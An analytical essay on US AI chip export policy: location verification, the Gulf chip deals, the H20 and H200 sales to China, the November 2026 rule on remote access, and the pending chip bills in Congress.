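A smuggler could not fake the location of a chip in Shenzhen by relaying the server's messages through an ordinary computer in Singapore, because the relay would add a delay. The smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and copy it to a device near the server. If every chip has a different key, the smuggler would have to repeat this for each one, probably with expensive laboratory equipment. A software flaw that exposed the keys would be much more serious, since smugglers could use it on thousands of chips.

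The cost per chip may be modest. Nvidia's H100 already has a unique built-in key, which customers can use to check that the chip is genuine, and one server can check many chips. Most of the expense would probably come from running trusted servers near every major cluster and following up failed checks. Some high-security data centres have no outside connection and would need a separate arrangement. IAPS asked for a feasibility study, so it did not treat these questions as settled.

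IAPS describes the technology as "privacy-protecting", and this seems right for the basic check. The check shows the server's operator which chip replied and roughly how far away it could be, but nothing about the chip's work. A circle with a 1,000 km radius reveals less than the delivery address on the export paperwork. A registry that links chips to their owners would be more intrusive. Foreign buyers might also fear that a chip that responds to an American server could be shut down remotely. The check does not require a shutdown function, but buyers would have to trust the manufacturer or inspect the chip's software to be sure that there was none.

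Remote use is the largest gap in location verification, because a chip in Malaysia sends the same reply whether the customer renting it is in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House told agencies to explore "new and existing" location verification features, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025). But *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*, a newsletter article, noted that the plan contained no apparent restrictions on cloud services, so a legal cluster in Malaysia could still serve customers Washington objected to.

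Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA* that remote access was a far more likely form of diversion than smuggling. If he is right, location verification would solve the smaller part of the problem. IAPS's proposed reports from cloud companies would help the government learn about rentals but would not stop them.

### Caps, checks or country deals

With reliable location checks, the United States would have less reason to limit how many chips Poland or India could buy. IAPS argued that the checks could even let companies sell to riskier destinations, such as the Middle East, with less danger that the chips would end up in China.

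Location checks address smuggling better than caps do, because they target chips that have been moved and don't restrict honest buyers. Caps do more to limit remote use, since fewer chips in Tier 2 countries means fewer for Chinese companies to rent there. A replacement rule without caps would therefore need effective limits on renting as well as location checks.

The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* suggested that the administration might instead require licences worldwide without tiers, remove the exception for small orders, or target smuggling hotspots such as Southeast Asia. Removing the exception would have closed an easy route for front companies, but it would have given BIS many more applications to process.

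The administration turned first to deals with individual governments, starting in the Gulf. Washington can tailor each deal to the country's circumstances and ask for investment or security commitments in return. But the Gulf could also have received large numbers of chips under the AI Diffusion Rule. The Carnegie Endowment calculated that the rule could have allowed many hundreds of thousands there by 2027, if companies met its security conditions.

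Deals were also slow. Commerce did not approve 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for the Emirati company G42 until November 2025, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. Depending on the model, those chips equal roughly 80,000 to 130,000 H100s by BIS's measure. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a national verified end user the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s by the end of that year, although G42 might not have qualified.

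The security terms matter more than the form of the agreement. David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, suggested that inspectors could detect smuggling by visiting a data centre and counting server racks. Mowshowitz objected that someone could replace the chips with dummies. Location verification would catch this, because a dummy has no key to sign a reply with, and Washington could require such checks in any deal. Mowshowitz was willing to accept deals in place of the rule if they protected the chips and access to them as well as the rule did, but the terms were not public in May 2025, so outsiders could not tell whether the deals met that standard.

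## From the Gulf chip deals to December 2026: what took the rule's place

The Trump administration replaced the AI Diffusion Rule piece by piece. It made chip deals with Gulf governments, let Nvidia sell better chips to China and, in November 2026, issued a rule restricting the rental of computing power to Chinese companies. Wildeford's known comments on these steps concern only the sales to China.

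### The Gulf deals

President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia within days of the rescission. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies in a planned 5-gigawatt cluster. Saudi Arabia would get about 1 gigawatt of computing power, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk's Colossus in Tennessee, the largest AI cluster in the world at the time, had 200,000 chips.

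Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* concluded that G42 would get vastly more computing power than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed. If the chips were Nvidia's Blackwells, G42's 100,000 a year would equal roughly 230,000 to 370,000 H100s. The rule would have let an approved company accumulate up to 320,000 H100s in one country, but only by 2027.

Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) argued in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* that the deals strengthened America's lead and that Washington could manage the risks. They based their case on Gulf money, closer ties to American technology, and electricity, which data centres in the United States were struggling to get.

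Zvi Mowshowitz doubted the point about electricity, since the United States has plenty of natural gas and could generate the power itself. Five gigawatts is only about 1 percent of average American electricity consumption. The argument about building speed was also weak, since Just Security later cited a model in which the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, compared with two years in the United States.

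Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, proposed judging the deals by the number of chips, who would benefit, the security measures and what the Gulf states gave up in return. Outsiders could check little of this. When Commerce approved the first large shipments in November 2025, it cited "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, wanted Washington to write such standards into its rules to give emerging markets a reason to choose American technology over Chinese.

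The shipments were also much smaller than announced. Humain, the Saudi state AI company, had spoken of 600,000 chips over three years, but it and G42 each got approval for about 35,000. By July 2026 only a "first batch" had reached G42.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited large Gulf clusters through caps and published security conditions, partly to stop Chinese companies from using them. The deals relied on licence conditions for the same purpose. Those conditions could have worked only while the Gulf states still needed licences.

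### The H20 and H200

The rule had kept the near-ban on advanced chips for China and tried to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. The administration then loosened the ban itself.

Nvidia's H20 calculates slowly but has fast memory. That suits it to running models, because a chip has to read a model's weights from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer. In April 2025, *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* (Hausenloy, 2025) quoted Wildeford as saying that the H20 had "vastly superior bandwidth and latency" to anything China could produce, and that China was powering its AI by buying hundreds of thousands of them. Hausenloy used Wildeford's description of China's dependence on the chip to argue for a ban.

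The administration halted H20 sales that month and reversed itself in July, as Becher recounts in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. It later attached a 15 percent fee to the sales, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the reversal as an attempt to return to the pre-October 2022 policy of trying to keep China some distance behind and dependent on American chips. Rhodium Group doubted this would work, because Beijing was by then determined to supply itself.

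On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200 is as fast as an H100 at computing, has better memory, and is about six times as powerful as the H20.

Wildeford reacted in several posts, which Mowshowitz collected in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*. Trump had promised "conditions that allow for continued strong National Security", and Wildeford wondered what they would be. Wildeford also endorsed a critique by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations and condensed it into four points:

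- China would get chips about two years ahead of what it could make.
- The sales would not do much to slow China's own chip development.
- Large quantities would be all China needed to compete with American AI and cloud companies.
- The United States would get nothing in return except its 25 percent.

"Right now we have a huge compute advantage," Wildeford wrote. "This gives a lot of that away." He considered the H200 decision "way, way worse" than selling the H20, but "way, way less bad" than selling the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia hoped to offer in China. The Justice Department had announced the same day a guilty plea in a case about smuggling H100s and H200s to China. Wildeford said the department "really gets it" and that Trump should listen.

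Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reported, citing a person familiar with the discussions, that administration officials saw less risk in the sales because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. Huawei can build such systems by linking many weaker chips, but that uses up chips faster, and Huawei could not make many. Even if one Huawei system matches one Nvidia system, China would still have far more computing power with H200s than without them.

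ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argued that because developers find it costly to switch chip platforms, sales now could keep Chinese companies on Nvidia's platform and fund American research. ITIF opposed the US government's cut of the revenue for that reason. But it also noted that the Chinese government was trying to restrict the use of American chips, which weakens the argument because developers may not be free to choose.

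Wildeford's third point depended on how many chips were sold. Mowshowitz cited a CNBC estimate that the sales could bring in $3.5 billion a quarter. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, that would be roughly 350,000 to 470,000 H200s a year, more than Epoch AI's total count of chips allegedly diverted through the end of 2025. Sales on that scale would have made the AI Diffusion Rule's precautions against smuggling seem largely irrelevant.

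BIS carried out the decision in January 2026. It replaced its presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review, capped each chip's sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers, and required independent testing in the United States. The sales limit partly answers Wildeford's question about conditions, but it is generous for chips that sell as well as Nvidia's.

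Wildeford returned to the subject on 29 April 2026 in the Future of Life Institute interview *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology (with Peter Wildeford)*. The published summary lists export controls as a topic but does not give his position on them. His H200 posts appear to be his most detailed public comments on chip sales.

### A worldwide licence, and an exemption for the UAE

In early 2026 the press reported a draft rule that would have required American approval for chip exports to any country. It would have revived the broadest part of the AI Diffusion Rule and shown BIS who was buying chips worldwide. The draft was apparently the rule that BIS sent to the White House in February and withdrew in March. BIS has not reinstated worldwide licensing.

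On 14 July, however, the administration published a rule that put the UAE in the same export category as long-standing NATO allies, Just Security reported. G42 could now buy any number of advanced chips and host the most capable models without the security conditions on its earlier shipments. In the terms of the AI Diffusion Rule, the UAE had moved from Tier 2 to something close to Tier 1, a status the rule never gave Poland.

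The change also removed the limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres in the UAE, because those limits had been conditions of the licences. The weakness of controlling remote access country by country through licences is that the conditions lapse once a country no longer needs a licence.

Just Security found little that the United States had received in exchange. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned, which would give Washington more oversight, but the UAE made no visible concession on its ties with China. The article also pointed to the Trump family's financial links with G42's royal owner through a cryptocurrency firm. It suggested the administration probably wanted to revive stalled investments and reward the UAE's support in the war with Iran.

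The chip rules hardly addressed the risk of war damage to data centres. Iranian drones and missiles had hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Just Security calculated that a six-month construction delay, 10 percent higher building costs and war insurance would make a data centre in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States. The UAE may therefore import fewer chips than the law now allows.

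### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts remote access by regulating the chips. As Morrison Foerster explains, a company needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed state. The same applies if the data centre supplies those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

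"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings, because BIS adds up the TPP of data centres that are networked to work as a unit. If they buy chips for local customers and later use them to serve Chinese customers, that change can also require a licence. Operators that were already supplying this much to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

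Below the limit, a Chinese developer could still slowly train a model like the one that alarmed investors in January 2025. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for the final training run of V3 assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour, which implies 2.8 million chip-hours, or about five months on 760 similar chips. By late 2026, however, such a model was far behind the best, and the limit would be a serious obstacle to training a leading model.

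It may do less to stop Chinese companies from serving customers. Training needs thousands of chips in constant communication, but separate groups of chips can answer different users' questions. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres and use them all to run its models. To prevent this, BIS would have to lower the limit or count chips by customer as well as by data centre.

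Even so, the November rule deals with remote access more directly than the AI Diffusion Rule, which relied heavily on caps. Under the November rule, a data centre in Poland can buy any number of chips, provided it does not rent too many to Chinese companies. The rule also applies worldwide, so it should restore some of the protection that the administration gave up in the UAE in July.

Enforcement depends on what companies know about their customers. A Chinese developer could rent through a front company, much as smugglers buy through one, and the data centre's operator would have to notice. BIS (2026) said that the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on physical shipments, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. BIS also made claims in the rule about whether earlier rentals were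 legal, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

BIS targeted smuggling with a shorter list of countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The first four are in Southeast Asia, a smuggling hotspot. The older requirements for the Gulf (except the UAE) and other places of concern remain. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company such as Oracle could therefore expand in Malaysia without the old 7 percent limit, but would still face the limit on Chinese customers.

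This addresses the complaint that the AI Diffusion Rule treated Portugal and Switzerland as suspects. It does less to stop smuggling, because a front company can move to a country that is not on the list, and BIS may not notice until the chips are gone. The rule also tightens checks on factories that make chips for unapproved designers, which is how Huawei reportedly got its dies from TSMC.

Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the new rule does not control model weights, so the protection of weights stored abroad now depends largely on the companies that own them.

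### The chip bills in Congress

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill and a Senate committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

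Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the chip measures needed, gave it on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that congressional leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defence bill and expected to release the full text within days. The measures are not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

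The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Wildeford considered such sales far worse than sales of the H200. Adamson, Khan and colleagues estimated in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips there and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, it would gain less than four times as much. The 31-fold figure is a best case, since H200 sales were legal for most of that year and smuggling did not stop.

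The fixed ban would also temporarily stop a pattern that McGuire had warned about. If Washington approves any chip that is 18 months old, China is allowed better chips every time Nvidia releases a new generation. But the H200 would still be available case by case under the ban.

The other two measures appear to be the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported chips, and the Match Act, which would press allies such as the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment. Location checks would help most in the countries where BIS no longer plans to require licences, because they could reveal a missing chip even if nobody had reviewed its sale.
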